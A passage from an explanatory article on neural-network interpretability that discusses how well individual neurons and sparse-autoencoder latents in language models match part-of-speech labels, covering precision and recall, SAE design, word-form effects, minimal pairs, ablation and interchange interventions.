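Each latent responds to a small share of nouns and an even smaller share of other words, but the group as a whole looks like a noun detector with many false positives. Real latents are not independent, however, and if all 34 fired on the same 3% of other words, the group's false-positive rate would also be 3%. The group could even consist of one excellent noun latent and 33 that mostly add false positives.

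The probes' weights are weak evidence of which tags have their own latent. For verbs, latent 94414 has a weight of about 2.2, clearly larger than any other latent's. Determiners, coordinating conjunctions, pronouns and punctuation also each have a dominant latent, while adjectives, adverbs and proper nouns do not. But a latent with a large weight can still match the tag badly, for the same reasons a neuron can. The precision and recall of latent 94414 would show whether Llama's SAE has a verb latent, but Bondielli and colleagues report these scores only for groups of latents.

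### Latents that fire on many words

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested latents one by one, but only those that fire on more than 10% of tokens. They used SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and about 200,000 tokens from the Brown Corpus, an older tagged collection of American English. For each latent, they used AUROC to measure how well a part of speech predicts whether the latent fires. Because the label and the firing are both yes-or-no, this AUROC is the average of the latent's precision and the share of tokens it doesn't fire on that lie outside the category.

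Single parts of speech were mostly poor predictors of when these latents fired. Sun and colleagues got better predictions by combining nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs into one class of "meaningful words", which reached an AUROC of about 0.8 for many of these latents in the early layers. A latent would get this score if, for example, 80% of the tokens it fired on were meaningful words and 80% of the tokens it didn't fire on were other words.

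But the broad class had an advantage because it contains more words. Verbs are about 11% of the words in GUM, so a latent that fires on 40% of words has a precision for verbs of at most 28% and an AUROC of at most 0.64. Content words make up about 44% of GUM, so such a latent could score much higher on them. Still, 0.8 is well above the 0.5 expected by chance, so these latents do seem to follow a distinction between content words and function words that is missing from the 17 tags.

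Many of the latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. In layer 2, one member of a pair fires on words that carry much of the meaning, and the other fires on proper nouns and function words such as "the" and "in". A latent's activation can't be negative, so the SAE needs two latents to do what one gated neuron could do with positive and negative activations.

Frequently firing latents like these can produce most of a tag's false alarms if they are in its group. This may have happened in Llama, since the coverage rule is more likely to select latents that fire often.

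### How the type of SAE changes the match

The SAE may also cause a poor match. Researchers can check this on an artificial language, where they know the categories exactly. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (Menon, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) defines a grammar for a small fragment of English with six parts of speech, each containing ten words: nouns, pronouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and conjunctions. A sentence might consist of a noun, a verb, an adjective, another noun and an adverb, with no grammatical endings or agreement.

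They trained a small two-layer transformer on these sentences and then trained SAEs on its activations. In a TopK SAE, they found single latents that closely matched four of the categories. The correlation between activation and label was 0.999 for adverbs, 0.985 for adjectives, 0.964 for verbs and 0.932 for conjunctions. Both false alarms and misses lower the correlation, so these are good matches. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty had no such latents.

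Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, used the same grammar to compare four types of SAE, each with 256 latents. The types differ in when a latent fires:

| Type | A latent fires when |
|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | a weighted sum of the model's activations passes a threshold |
| TopK | its weighted sum is among the $k$ largest |
| SpaDE | the model's activations are close to the latent's own reference point, compared with those of other latents |

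If a model places nouns at 1 on a line, verbs at 2 and adjectives at 3, a ReLU latent can't fire on verbs without also firing on nouns or adjectives, because it fires on everything beyond some point. A latent that fires only near 2 can pick out the verbs. This is the same idea as labelling a neuron by a range of activation, except that the SAE learns the range.

SpaDE, which Hindupur and colleagues designed, computes its latents as

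$$f = \text{sparsemax}(-\lambda d_1, -\lambda d_2, \dots)$$

Here $d_j$ is the squared distance between the model's activations and the reference point of latent $j$, and $\lambda$ is a scale learned in training. Sparsemax turns the scores into numbers that sum to 1 and sets low scores to exactly zero. With two latents, scores of −1 and −1.4 give 0.7 and 0.3, while scores of −1 and −3 give 1 and 0. The number of active latents can therefore vary from token to token, unlike in a TopK SAE.

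Hindupur and colleagues first tested the four types on clusters of points in a plane. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 of 1 for a cluster that a straight line could separate from the others, but stayed below about 0.5 for one that no line could separate. SpaDE reached 1 on both.

On the artificial grammar, SpaDE's best latents again had an F1 of 1, so each fired on every word of one part of speech and on nothing else. ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored lower, and their scores peaked at different levels of sparsity for different parts of speech, so no single setting suited all of them. A TopK SAE has only one value of $k$, but the parts of speech needed different values for an accurate reconstruction because some vary along more dimensions than others.

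If anything, the comparison was unfair to SpaDE, because Hindupur and colleagues took its settings from the earlier tests but chose the other types' settings by their F1 scores on the grammar. A more serious limitation is that the grammar has only ten verbs, whereas GUM has 4,479 distinct verb forms, many of which can also be nouns. Nobody has shown that a SpaDE latent would match the VERB tag in real English. But the model and the labels were the same for all four types, so the differences in F1 must come from the SAEs. Bondielli and colleagues used one TopK SAE, and another type might have given different groups for the same activations.

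Training choices have a similar effect in models of real language. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) trained the first 20% of an SAE's latents to stay similar from one token to the next, which suits the topic of a text but not its parts of speech, and left the other 80% free to capture the rest. They used an automatic tagger to label text and trained probes on the latents of SAEs for Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B.

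The free latents alone were enough to recover the parts of speech. In an SAE divided the same way but with no pressure on latents to stay similar, the first 20% of latents held almost all of this information. So a researcher looking for a verb latent would have to search different parts of the two SAEs, even though the underlying model is the same.

Bhalla and colleagues also found that small changes to the autoencoder affected how well probes using five latents could identify parts of speech in Pythia. Enlarging the first set from 20% to 50% of the latents lowered the score by 0.08. Training that set's activations to resemble those on a randomly chosen earlier token, instead of the one just before, lowered it by 0.10. The same changes raised the score for identifying which passage a token came from by 0.09 and 0.11, respectively.

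## How to find what a neuron responds to instead

When a neuron fires on many tokens outside its label, researchers can look for a description that fits it better. They can start by sorting the firings they have already recorded. Often several explanations still fit, and to choose between them, researchers have to run the model on different text or on sentences written to test them.

### Sorting the firings outside the label

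The invented passive-verb neuron from earlier fires on 1,980 tokens that don't have the label. Suppose we sort the unlabelled tokens by word, part of speech, dependency relation and neighbouring word, and find these groups:

| Group | Tokens | False alarms | Share on which the neuron fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past participles that modify a noun | 600 | 540 | 90% |
| "By" after a passive verb | 250 | 230 | 92% |
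| Nouns | 17,000 | 510 | 3% |
| All other tokens | 81,150 | 700 | 0.9% |

Participles and nouns produce about the same number of false alarms, but only because nouns are so common. The neuron fires on nearly all the participles and hardly any of the nouns, so only the participles and "by" should be added to the label. Adding them raises precision from 32% to 59% and F1 from 0.48 to 0.72. We then need to check the new label on fresh text, because we chose it to fit these firings.

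Neighbouring words matter because a neuron may respond more to what comes before a token than to the token itself. A neuron that fires on whatever follows "was" would fire in "was chased", but also in "was tall" and "was there". *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) reports many neurons that depend on the previous token, most often in layers 4 to 6. However, the most common type fires on a single word or part of a word.

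That paper also automates the sorting. It applies several hundred yes-or-no labels to every token, some based on spelling (does the token contain a digit?) and others on an automatic tagger's output. For each neuron and label, it measures how much of the variation in activation disappears once we know the label:

$$\text{reduction in variance} = 1 - \frac{\text{average variance within the two groups}}{\text{total variance}}$$

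The average is weighted by group size, so the result equals the square of the correlation from the section on measures. If the invented neuron's activation is always 1 or 0, the original label accounts for 30% of its variance and the wider one for 54%.

Tagging errors can also cause many of the false alarms on particular phrases. *Throwing fuel on the embers* (2016) examines the British National Corpus's tagging of "going to work", in which "work" can be a noun (a place to go) or a verb (something to do). Of 274 clear cases, 167 had the wrong tag, including 157 of the 186 verbs. Few phrases are mistagged this often, but here a neuron that correctly fired on all 186 verbs would appear to have 157 false alarms.

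It also helps to group examples of a neuron firing, from weak activations to strong ones. *Circuit Insights* (2025) finds that if an SAE latent has one dominant meaning and some weaker ones, descriptions written from its strongest activations almost always mention only the dominant one. It instead samples both weak and strong activations and groups the examples by the parts of the model that caused the latent to fire.

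### What precision and recall suggest

Gurnee and colleagues use precision and recall as a first guide. High precision with low recall suggests that the neuron responds to something narrower than the label, such as French nouns instead of all French text. The tokens to sort are then the labeled ones on which the neuron doesn't fire. High recall with low precision can mean either that the neuron responds to a broader category or that it is polysemantic. All the polysemantic compound-word neurons had higher recall than precision.

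Precision and recall can't separate these two explanations because they depend only on how many tokens outside the label the neuron fires on, not on which ones. Suppose 11% of tokens are main verbs and 6% are auxiliaries. A neuron that fires on all main verbs and auxiliaries has a recall of 100% and a precision of 65% for main verbs. A neuron that fires on all main verbs, closing brackets and river names would have the same scores if the brackets and river names together also made up 6% of tokens.

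Gurnee and colleagues suggest grouping the texts on which a neuron fires and asking whether the groups share a meaning. A neuron that fires on knives, forks and spoons is "faceted" because its groups are related, while one that fires on dice and poetry is polysemantic. They acknowledge that this judgment is subjective, but testing whether the proposed category predicts new firings can make it less so. If a neuron fires on "was", "has" and "will" as well as on main verbs, the category "verbs including auxiliaries" predicts that it will also fire on "might", whereas a list of unrelated inputs gives no such prediction.

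### A category with several parts

Sometimes no single neuron matches a label well, but a probe with several neurons does. This could be because of superposition, where polysemantic neurons together identify the category, or because the category has parts, each with its own neuron. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate the problem with athletes, using 5,000 short texts that each end in the name of a player from one of five sports.

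Suppose the sports are equally common. In one imaginary model, each of five neurons fires on the players of one sport. In another, each of five neurons fires on all athletes, but only a fifth of its firings are on athletes.

| | One neuron per sport | Five polysemantic neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of each neuron for "athlete" | 100% | 20% |
| Recall of each neuron | 20% | 100% |
| F1 of each neuron | 0.33 | 0.33 |
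| Neurons that fire on any one athlete | 1 | 5 |

The F1 scores are the same, and in both models a probe could use the five neurons together to identify athletes. Gurnee and colleagues propose testing whether the neurons fire together, as shown in the last row. They found that only one of the sport neurons fires for each athlete, so "athlete" looks like a category made up of narrower ones.

This test works when the category is a union, like athletes of any sport, but fails when it is an intersection, like living female soccer players. Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons for a person's gender and for whether the person is alive, so a model could identify these players by combining neurons for "living", "female" and "soccer". All three would fire on every such player, just as polysemantic neurons in superposition would. To tell the two cases apart, we would have to look at what else each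 neuron fires on. The "living" neuron should fire on living people of every kind, while a polysemantic neuron should fire on inputs that have no such common property.

The labels of a union's parts need the same checks as the label of the whole. The sport neurons, for example, divide up athletes neatly even though, as described earlier, athletes are not what they actually respond to.

In grammar, "verb" could be a union of passive verbs and other verbs, as the two Pythia neurons from the earlier section suggest. We could test this by checking how often both neurons fire on the same verb. "Barks" is an intersection because it is a singular, present-tense verb, so several neurons firing on it together would not be evidence of superposition.

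### Testing for word form

A neuron that fires on "bank" in "the bank lent me money" and in "the bank of the river" might seem to combine two unrelated meanings. It might also simply respond to the word "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how much of the overlap between neurons' activations comes from shared words and how much from shared meanings. They compared pairs of sentences of four kinds:

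| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" (money) and "bank" (money) | "bank" (money) and "bank" (river) |
| Different word | "bank" (river) and "shore" | "bank" (money) and "kitchen" |

For each pair, they took the activations of all the MLP neurons in a layer at the target word and calculated the cosine similarity of the two lists. If $M$ is the average similarity for one kind of pair, their lexical contribution ratio is

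$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{M_{\text{same word, different meaning}} - M_{\text{different word, same meaning}}}{M_{\text{same word, same meaning}} - M_{\text{different word, different meaning}}}$$

The ratio can be converted into the share of the overlap that comes from word form, but the two are easy to confuse. Suppose that sharing a word adds $F$ to the similarity and sharing a meaning adds $S$, whatever else the sentences share. The numerator is then $F - S$ and the denominator $F + S$, so a ratio of 0 means that word and meaning contribute equally. The share due to word form is $F/(F+S)$, which equals $(1 + R_{\text{lex}})/2$. Ait Hou and Hwa found that the two contributions add up almost exactly, so this conversion should be reasonable.

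They tested nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama 2, on 407 nouns and verbs with at least two clearly different meanings. In every model, sharing a word led to more overlap than sharing a meaning. In GPT-2, the ratio fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, which means the share due to word form fell from about 87% to about 65%. In Llama 2 13B, the ratio started at 0.91 and reached a minimum of 0.25.

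Much of this may come straight from the input. Word embeddings, which contain no context, already have ratios of 0.71 to 0.89. Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the effect isn't merely inherited, because in the GPT-type models the ratio is higher in the first MLP layer than in the embeddings. But in GPT-2 it rises only from 0.71 to 0.74, then drops to 0.63 by the second layer. This looks more like a model that starts with the word and gradually adds its meaning.

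For single neurons, they first identified "form detectors", which have consistent activations on one word and different activations on other words. They then compared each neuron's average activation on the word's two meanings. In GPT-2, 67.3% of the form detectors were "sense-blind", meaning that the two averages were less than half a standard deviation apart. Only 0.1% had averages more than two standard deviations apart. The true share of sense-blind neurons could well be higher, because with about ten sentences per meaning, roughly a quarter of neurons with no real difference would show a gap of more than half a standard deviation by chance.

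Many neurons still appear polysemantic after word form is accounted for. When Ait Hou and Hwa adjusted a standard polysemanticity score for form detectors, only 6.5% of the neurons flagged as polysemantic in GPT-2's layer 6 were no longer flagged. The average across all layers was 10.4%. They describe this reduction as a conservative lower bound.

SAEs don't remove the problem. Depending on the layer and the SAE, 18 to 36% of the latents active on these words fired similarly for both meanings. For GPT-2, using an SAE with four times as many latents made little difference.

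One of these latents, number 5132 in layer 8 of GPT-2, has the public label "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale". It fires on 47.5% of all inputs, so the label can describe only a small part of its firings. It also fires similarly on both meanings of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "dance". Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that it represents word form, but this doesn't follow. Its firing can't identify which of these 232 unrelated words is present, and any latent that fires on about half of all inputs regardless of meaning would pass the same test. It may be more like the frequently firing latents that Sun and colleagues studied.

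Ait Hou and Hwa also tested whether the distinction affects the model's predictions. For 53 words, they replaced the activations of 142 GPT-2 neurons at the target word with their averages and measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well.

| Neurons replaced | Change on sentences with meaning A | Change on sentences with meaning B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for meaning A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
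| Selective for meaning B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

Replacing the neurons for one meaning mostly affected sentences with that meaning, as expected. But replacing random neurons changed perplexity by 0.64 in the other direction, more than replacing the neurons for meaning A did, so only the effect for meaning B was clearly larger than that of random neurons. A separate test measured whether GPT-2 predicted words that fit the right meaning. Ablating the selective neurons lowered accuracy by 8 points from 73%, compared with less than 1 point for the sense-blind neurons. The sense-blind neurons may matter so little because information about the word is spread over many neurons. Probes could identify the word about 85% of the time whether they used selective, sense-blind or random neurons.

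These comparisons were all between word senses, either two meanings of a noun or two meanings of a verb, but the same problem probably affects grammatical labels. Going by the counts for "use" in GUM, a neuron that fires on every "use" would have 78% precision for verbs on this word, even though it doesn't distinguish verbs from nouns. To find out whether a supposed verb neuron responds only to a list of words like "use", we can check whether it fires on their noun uses and on verbs that aren't on the list.

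### Changing the text

A neuron can also seem to have a clear meaning only because of the text a researcher happens to use. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the sentences that gave the highest activations in four collections of text. Their "neurons" are dimensions of BERT's final layer output, read at a special token that stands for the whole sentence. For neuron 221, the top sentences depended on the source:

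| Source | Top sentences for neuron 221 |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | Questions about the meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages | Historical events, with a date at the start |
| Novels | Someone taking an object out of a pocket or bag |

A researcher with only one of these collections would have had a convincing label for neuron 221. The neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four collections, so neuron 221 was not unusual.

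Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them whether these were top sentences, meaning those furthest along a dimension or direction, or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 14% of the random sets, and 82% of the sets for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all the dimensions. A pattern among the top sentences is therefore no evidence that a dimension is special. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble each other. Each collection of text also occupies its own region of the space, so the top sentences differ between collections.

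Some relationships did hold across collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into five groups by activation and counted how often a given word appeared in each. Within a single collection, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group for 23 to 30% of neuron-word pairs. This happened in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, though that is still far more than chance would produce.

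MLP neurons are more likely than these dimensions to have a consistent meaning, according to the argument about privileged bases. But a label for an MLP neuron is much more convincing if its precision and recall are similar across different kinds of text, such as news, fiction and conversation. The choice of text can also affect whether a unit can be scored. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, the number of SAE latents available for evaluation changed with the text collection.

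Another option is to test words beyond those that occur in a collection. *From Input to Output* (2026) inserts every token in a model's vocabulary into a few short templates and records which tokens make an SAE latent fire. For one latent, the 45 stored examples consisted mostly of the word "the", but the scan found 22 other activating tokens that were absent from the examples. Together with related words in Italian, French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew, these tokens suggested that the latent responds to expressions of location. The method is good at finding missing words, but the templates provide very little context, so a neuron that responds to passives only when given a whole clause might not fire.

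### Minimal pairs

Even a large and varied collection doesn't show which property of a sentence makes a neuron fire, because its sentences differ in many ways at once. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one respect. *BLiMP* (2019) contains 67 sets of 1,000 English minimal pairs, generated from templates. Each pair matches a grammatical sentence, such as "Brett knew what many waiters find", with an ungrammatical one, such as "Brett knew that many waiters find".

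In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) used these pairs to select units in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. They mainly studied residual stream dimensions and took the activations at the last token. For each of the 67 phenomena, they kept the 1% of units whose activation size differed most reliably between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

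To test whether the selection was repeatable, they ran it separately on two halves of the pairs. The two selections shared 63 to 95% of their units. When they used only grammatical sentences and randomly labeled half of them ungrammatical, the overlap was 1.03%, about what two random selections of 1% of units would share.

The high overlap shows that the units respond to something systematic, though not necessarily the rule itself. If every pair in a set contrasts "what" with "that", units that carry information about "what" will be selected in both halves. The random labels don't rule this out, because they remove that contrast along with the grammatical one.

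*A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar minimal-pair method on MLP neurons and labels the top 5% of each module "grammar neurons". *Neuron-Level Linguistic Selectivity in LLMs via Minimal Pairs* scores every neuron in Qwen3 by how reliably it separates the two sentences of each pair. Selecting a fixed top 5% always yields some "grammar neurons", even in a model that has none, so the repeatability test and the random labels are essential.

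We can use pairs like these to find neurons that respond to errors, but for a grammatical label we need pairs in which both sentences are correct and only the category changes. "The dog has chased" and "the dog was chased" both contain the participle "chased", which is active in the first and passive in the second. A passive-verb neuron should fire only on the second "chased". The neuron that responds to anything after "was" would do the same, but we could rule it out by checking whether the neuron also fires on "tall" in "the dog was tall". *Construction Grammar Provides Unique Insight into Neural Language Models* (2023) points out, however, that not every construction has a close minimal pair.

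### A controlled measurement

Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, has developed a more general version of this comparison. It lets the rest of the input vary but controls how much. Wilam tested it on OpenCoder-1.5B, a model trained mainly on computer code, with elements of the programming language Python as the categories. For each element there are three sets of inputs:

| Set | Contents | Example for the "for" loop |
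|---|---|---|
| A | The target in its role | `for x in range(n):` |
| B | The same token in another role | "for" in a comment, a piece of quoted text or a name |
| C | Ordinary input | Python code generated without regard to any target |

A program generates the inputs and varies everything around the target, such as names, length and neighbouring code, at the rates found in 253,398 real Python files. It records every choice, so other researchers know exactly which inputs the model received.

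Set C provides the unit of measurement. Write $\mu_i$ for neuron $i$'s average activation on ordinary code and $\sigma_i$ for its standard deviation, both taken at the same kind of position as the target. The neuron's response to the role is

$$\text{response}_i = \text{mean}_A\!\left(\frac{a_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right) - \text{mean}_B\!\left(\frac{a_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

Subtracting the average for set B removes what the token contributes regardless of its role. Dividing by $\sigma_i$ makes neurons comparable, since a difference of 0.5 is large for a neuron whose activation normally varies by 0.1 but negligible for one whose activation varies by 10. A response of 2 means the neuron's activation is two standard deviations higher in the target role.

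Wilam then generates a second set of inputs with the same basic code shapes but new surroundings. Each set gives a list of responses, one per neuron. The distance between the two lists shows how much the result depends on incidental details, and Wilam uses it as the unit for comparing any other two lists. The median cosine similarity between the two sets of responses was 0.986. Wilam warns that this comparison underestimates the uncertainty because both sets share the same shapes, and therefore calculates confidence intervals by resampling the shapes.

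Two null checks test whether the method finds a response where there is none. One shuffles the labels of sets A and B, and the other compares two halves of a single set. Any two finite samples differ a little, so both checks produce small responses. For the 31 elements that Wilam checked, the median real response was 10.7 times the 95th percentile of the shuffled results and 12.8 times that of the split-half results.

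The method can separate two roles of the same token. In Python, "for" can introduce a loop or appear inside an expression that builds a list. Wilam took the 5% of neurons with the largest responses for each role, and the two groups overlapped by about 25%. Two random groups would overlap by 5%, and groups from two draws of loop examples would overlap by 87%. This is consistent with the strong effect of word form that Ait Hou and Hwa found, since subtracting set B is meant to remove that effect.

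The results depend on the researcher's choices. Changing the mix of surrounding code moved the responses by a median of 2.3 times the distance between the two draws, and changing which positions count as the same kind altered which neurons were selected. For eight elements, including "for", the surrounding code also differed more between sets A and B than Wilam had planned. Nobody has repeated the measurement on a second model. A list of neurons also applies to only one stage of training, since the neurons for all 169 elements tested were still changing at the last stage measured (Wilam, 2026, *Representational drift in a code model*).

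### An English version for "drink"

Wilam argues that the design would also work for natural language, with a tagger to identify roles and a separate set B for each word. Here is what it might look like for "drink" as a verb:

| Set | Contents | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A | "Drink" as a verb | "They often drink tea", "what the sailors drink" |
| B | "Drink" as a noun | "She ordered a cold drink", "from food to drink" |
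| C | Ordinary English sentences | A random sample from a large collection |

In a GPT-type model, the words before "drink" must already make its class clear, so "I saw her drink" doesn't fit in either set. The token should also be the same in every sentence, which excludes "Drink" at the start of a sentence.

The preceding words are the hardest to control. Verbs often follow "to" or "they", and nouns often follow "a" or an adjective, so a neuron that responds to the previous word could look like a verb neuron. We can't match these words completely, because they determine whether "drink" is a noun or a verb. But we can include exceptions like "from food to drink", where the noun follows "to", and check that the neuron fires on the verb after many different words.

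Suppose we measure two neurons, both with an average activation of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4 on ordinary text:

| | Average on the verb | Average on the noun | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Neuron 2 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 5.25 |

The two neurons would seem identical if we looked only at verbs, but neuron 1 responds mainly to the word "drink", while neuron 2 distinguishes its noun and verb uses. To apply the null checks, we would shuffle the noun and verb labels and compare two halves of the verb sentences. Neither check should produce a response close to 5.25.

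Neuron 2 could still be specific to "drink", or to words for consuming things, so we would repeat the measurement with unrelated words such as "walk", "answer" and "use", preferably ones we didn't use to find the neuron. Verbs like "precede", which have no noun use, need a different set B, such as sentences that mention the word in quotation marks. UD tags the quoted words as verbs too, so a response to them would count as a false alarm in the experiment but not when we compare the neuron with the treebank's labels.

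## How to test whether the model uses a neuron for its labelled category

A neuron could fire on every passive verb and nothing else, yet have no effect on how the model handles them. Its effect also depends on its output vector, which determines what it adds to the residual stream. If that vector is tiny, or if a second neuron fires on the same words and adds the opposite vector, the model makes the same predictions as without the neuron. In Antverg and Belinkov's terms, the neuron encodes the category, but the model doesn't use that information.

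Conversely, a neuron with low precision can matter a lot. The three neurons that fire on "social security" also fire on many other inputs, but the model may still rely on their sum. Researchers can find out what a neuron does by working out from its weights which words it promotes, removing its activation, or replacing its activation with the one from another input.

### Reading the effect on output words

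To predict the next token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. If $o_i$ is the output vector of neuron $i$ and $u_w$ the vector that the model uses to score token $w$, then, leaving aside a final rescaling, the neuron directly adds

$$a_i \, (u_w \cdot o_i)$$

to the score of $w$. For example, if the product $u_w \cdot o_i$ is 0.5 for "are" and −0.3 for "is", an activation of 2 raises the score of "are" by 1 and lowers that of "is" by 0.6.

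*On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) describes a neuron much like this. A positive activation promotes plural verb forms and suppresses singular ones, and a negative activation does the opposite. The neuron appears to get the subject's grammatical number from an attention head's output.

Checking a neuron's output weights can also help correct its label. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that always fire on punctuation at the end of a sentence. These neurons raise the scores of most capitalised tokens, especially words like "Finally" and "However", and lower those of most lower-case ones. But they also raise the scores of a few lower-case tokens such as "amazon" and "wordpress", so they probably also help the model write web addresses.

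This calculation covers only the direct path from the neuron to the output. A neuron in an early layer can also affect the output through later layers. To measure that effect, we have to run the model with the neuron's activation changed.

### Ablation

To ablate a neuron, researchers fix its activation at zero or at its average and compare the model's predictions with the original ones. If the activation is usually nonzero, for example around 0.3, setting it to zero gives later layers an unusual input, which may cause some of the change in predictions.

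Gurnee and colleagues ablated the neurons they had labelled for languages and types of text by setting them to zero on every token. In the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, ablating a single neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% on average. In the largest, with 6.9 billion, it raised the loss by only 0.2%. The loss on text in other contexts barely changed, so these neurons seem to match their labels both in when they fire and in what the model uses them for.

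The effect is 40 times smaller in the larger model, but that model also has 44 times as many neurons (about 524,000, compared with about 12,000). Each neuron's effect therefore shrinks roughly in line with its share of the model, so the smaller effect doesn't mean that the larger model's neuron is a worse match for French.

An ablation test supports a neuron's label if removing the neuron damages the model's predictions inside the labelled category and does little damage outside it. If removing a "verb neuron" spoils 30% of the model's verb predictions and also 30% of its noun predictions, the neuron is important, but not for verbs in particular.

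Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, show how often tests fail on the second point. They searched six models from the GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5 families for SAE latents that detect grammatical errors, using the minimal pairs from BLiMP. Removing an error detector should make ungrammatical sentences more likely without changing the probability of grammatical ones.

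For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2, removing the selected latents raised the log-likelihood of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26, while removing random latents lowered it by 0.02. But removing the selected latents also raised the log-likelihood of grammatical sentences by 0.23, so most of the effect was not specific to ungrammatical sentences. Across 13 grammatical phenomena and six models, only one phenomenon in one model clearly met all three of the study's criteria: an effect on ungrammatical sentences, stability on grammatical ones, and a larger effect on the ungrammatical ones.

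Their third criterion is stricter than it sounds, however, because the formula compares the likelihoods of the two sentences after ablation, not how much ablation changed them. A model that still assigns the grammatical sentence a higher likelihood fails, even if ablation narrowed the gap. The failures on grammatical sentences are therefore stronger evidence than failures on this criterion.

Disrupting neurons can selectively impair a category as broad as language. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks covering language and three kinds of reasoning. For each task, they disrupted the 0.1% of neurons with the largest estimated effect. Disrupting the neurons chosen for one language task lowered accuracy by an average of 20.4% on other language tasks, but by less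 than 0.5% on reasoning tasks. This shows that the neurons are selective for language but not for any one grammatical category. The damage to other language tasks suggests that different parts of grammar share many neurons.

The test also needs a control group of other neurons. Most neurons barely affect any given prediction, so changing almost any set of influential neurons will do more damage than changing a random set. A better control group has the same number of neurons in each layer as the chosen set, similar firing rates and a similar overall influence on the output, but no association with the category. It also helps to use several control groups, because a single group can give odd results, as the random neurons did in Ait Hou and Hwa's test on word meanings.

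### Swapping in another input's activation

Ablation can show that a neuron matters without showing what information it carries. Huang and colleagues used a more demanding test, the interchange intervention, in which they ran the model on one input but gave some neurons the activations they had on another. GPT-2 XL continues "We saw the trees, which" with "were". If a neuron carries information about whether the noun is singular or plural, giving it the activation it has on "tree" should change the next word to "was". Random damage is unlikely to produce the right new word, and the swapped value is one the neuron takes on an actual input.

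They chose six concepts that often appear in GPT-4's descriptions of neurons, including verbs and plural endings, and wrote two tasks for each. They ranked the neurons in three ways: by how confidently GPT-4's description linked them to the concept, by how well their activations correlated with the concept, and at random. For each ranking, they swapped the top 1% of neurons, then larger shares up to 100%, and counted how often the model gave the answer that fitted the second input.

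On most tasks, swapping neurons chosen by GPT-4's descriptions had about as much effect as swapping random ones. On numbers, it had more effect than swapping random neurons but far less than swapping neurons chosen by correlation. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest correlation accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. That 20% is still 1,280 neurons, and Huang and colleagues found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the model's answer.

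The correlation ranking had an advantage because it used activations from the test inputs themselves, but its success still shows that some neurons that track the concepts affect the answers. The poor result for GPT-4's descriptions is therefore partly due to the descriptions. The lack of single-neuron effects is also hard to interpret. If 50 neurons encode whether a noun is singular or plural and we swap one neuron's activation, the other 49 still encode the old number, and the model's answer will probably still match it.

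### Part-of-speech neurons in Llama 3

Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, report much larger effects for parts of speech in Llama-3-8B. They cut off sentences from the British National Corpus partway through and had GPT-4o-mini complete each fragment in ten ways. They kept a fragment only if the real next word and the next word in all ten completions had the same part of speech. This gave 2,000 fragments followed by nouns, 2,000 by verbs, 500 by adjectives and 300 by adverbs. They used half of the fragments to choose neurons and the other half to train and test classifiers.

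To measure how much each neuron contributed to a prediction, they used integrated gradients. This method raises the neuron's value $f_i$ from zero to its actual level in small steps and adds up the effect on the probability $P$ of the model's prediction:

$$\text{contribution}_i = \frac{f_i}{10} \sum_{k=1}^{10} \frac{\partial P}{\partial f_i}\bigg|_{\frac{k}{10} f_i}$$

Llama's neurons are gated, and $f_i$ here is only one of the two factors in the activation, $w_{\text{in}} \cdot x$.

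For each fragment, they listed the 5% of neurons in each layer with the largest contributions. Then, for each part of speech and layer, they selected the 100 neurons that appeared on these lists most often. This makes 12,800 selections across 32 layers and four parts of speech, but their results table lists only 6,623 different neurons, so each selected neuron was chosen for about two parts of speech on average.

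A chi-squared test then removed neurons that contributed about equally often to every part of speech. If $O_c$ is the number of times a neuron was listed for part of speech $c$, and $E_c$ the number expected from how common $c$ is in the data, then

$$\chi^2 = \sum_c \frac{(O_c - E_c)^2}{E_c}$$

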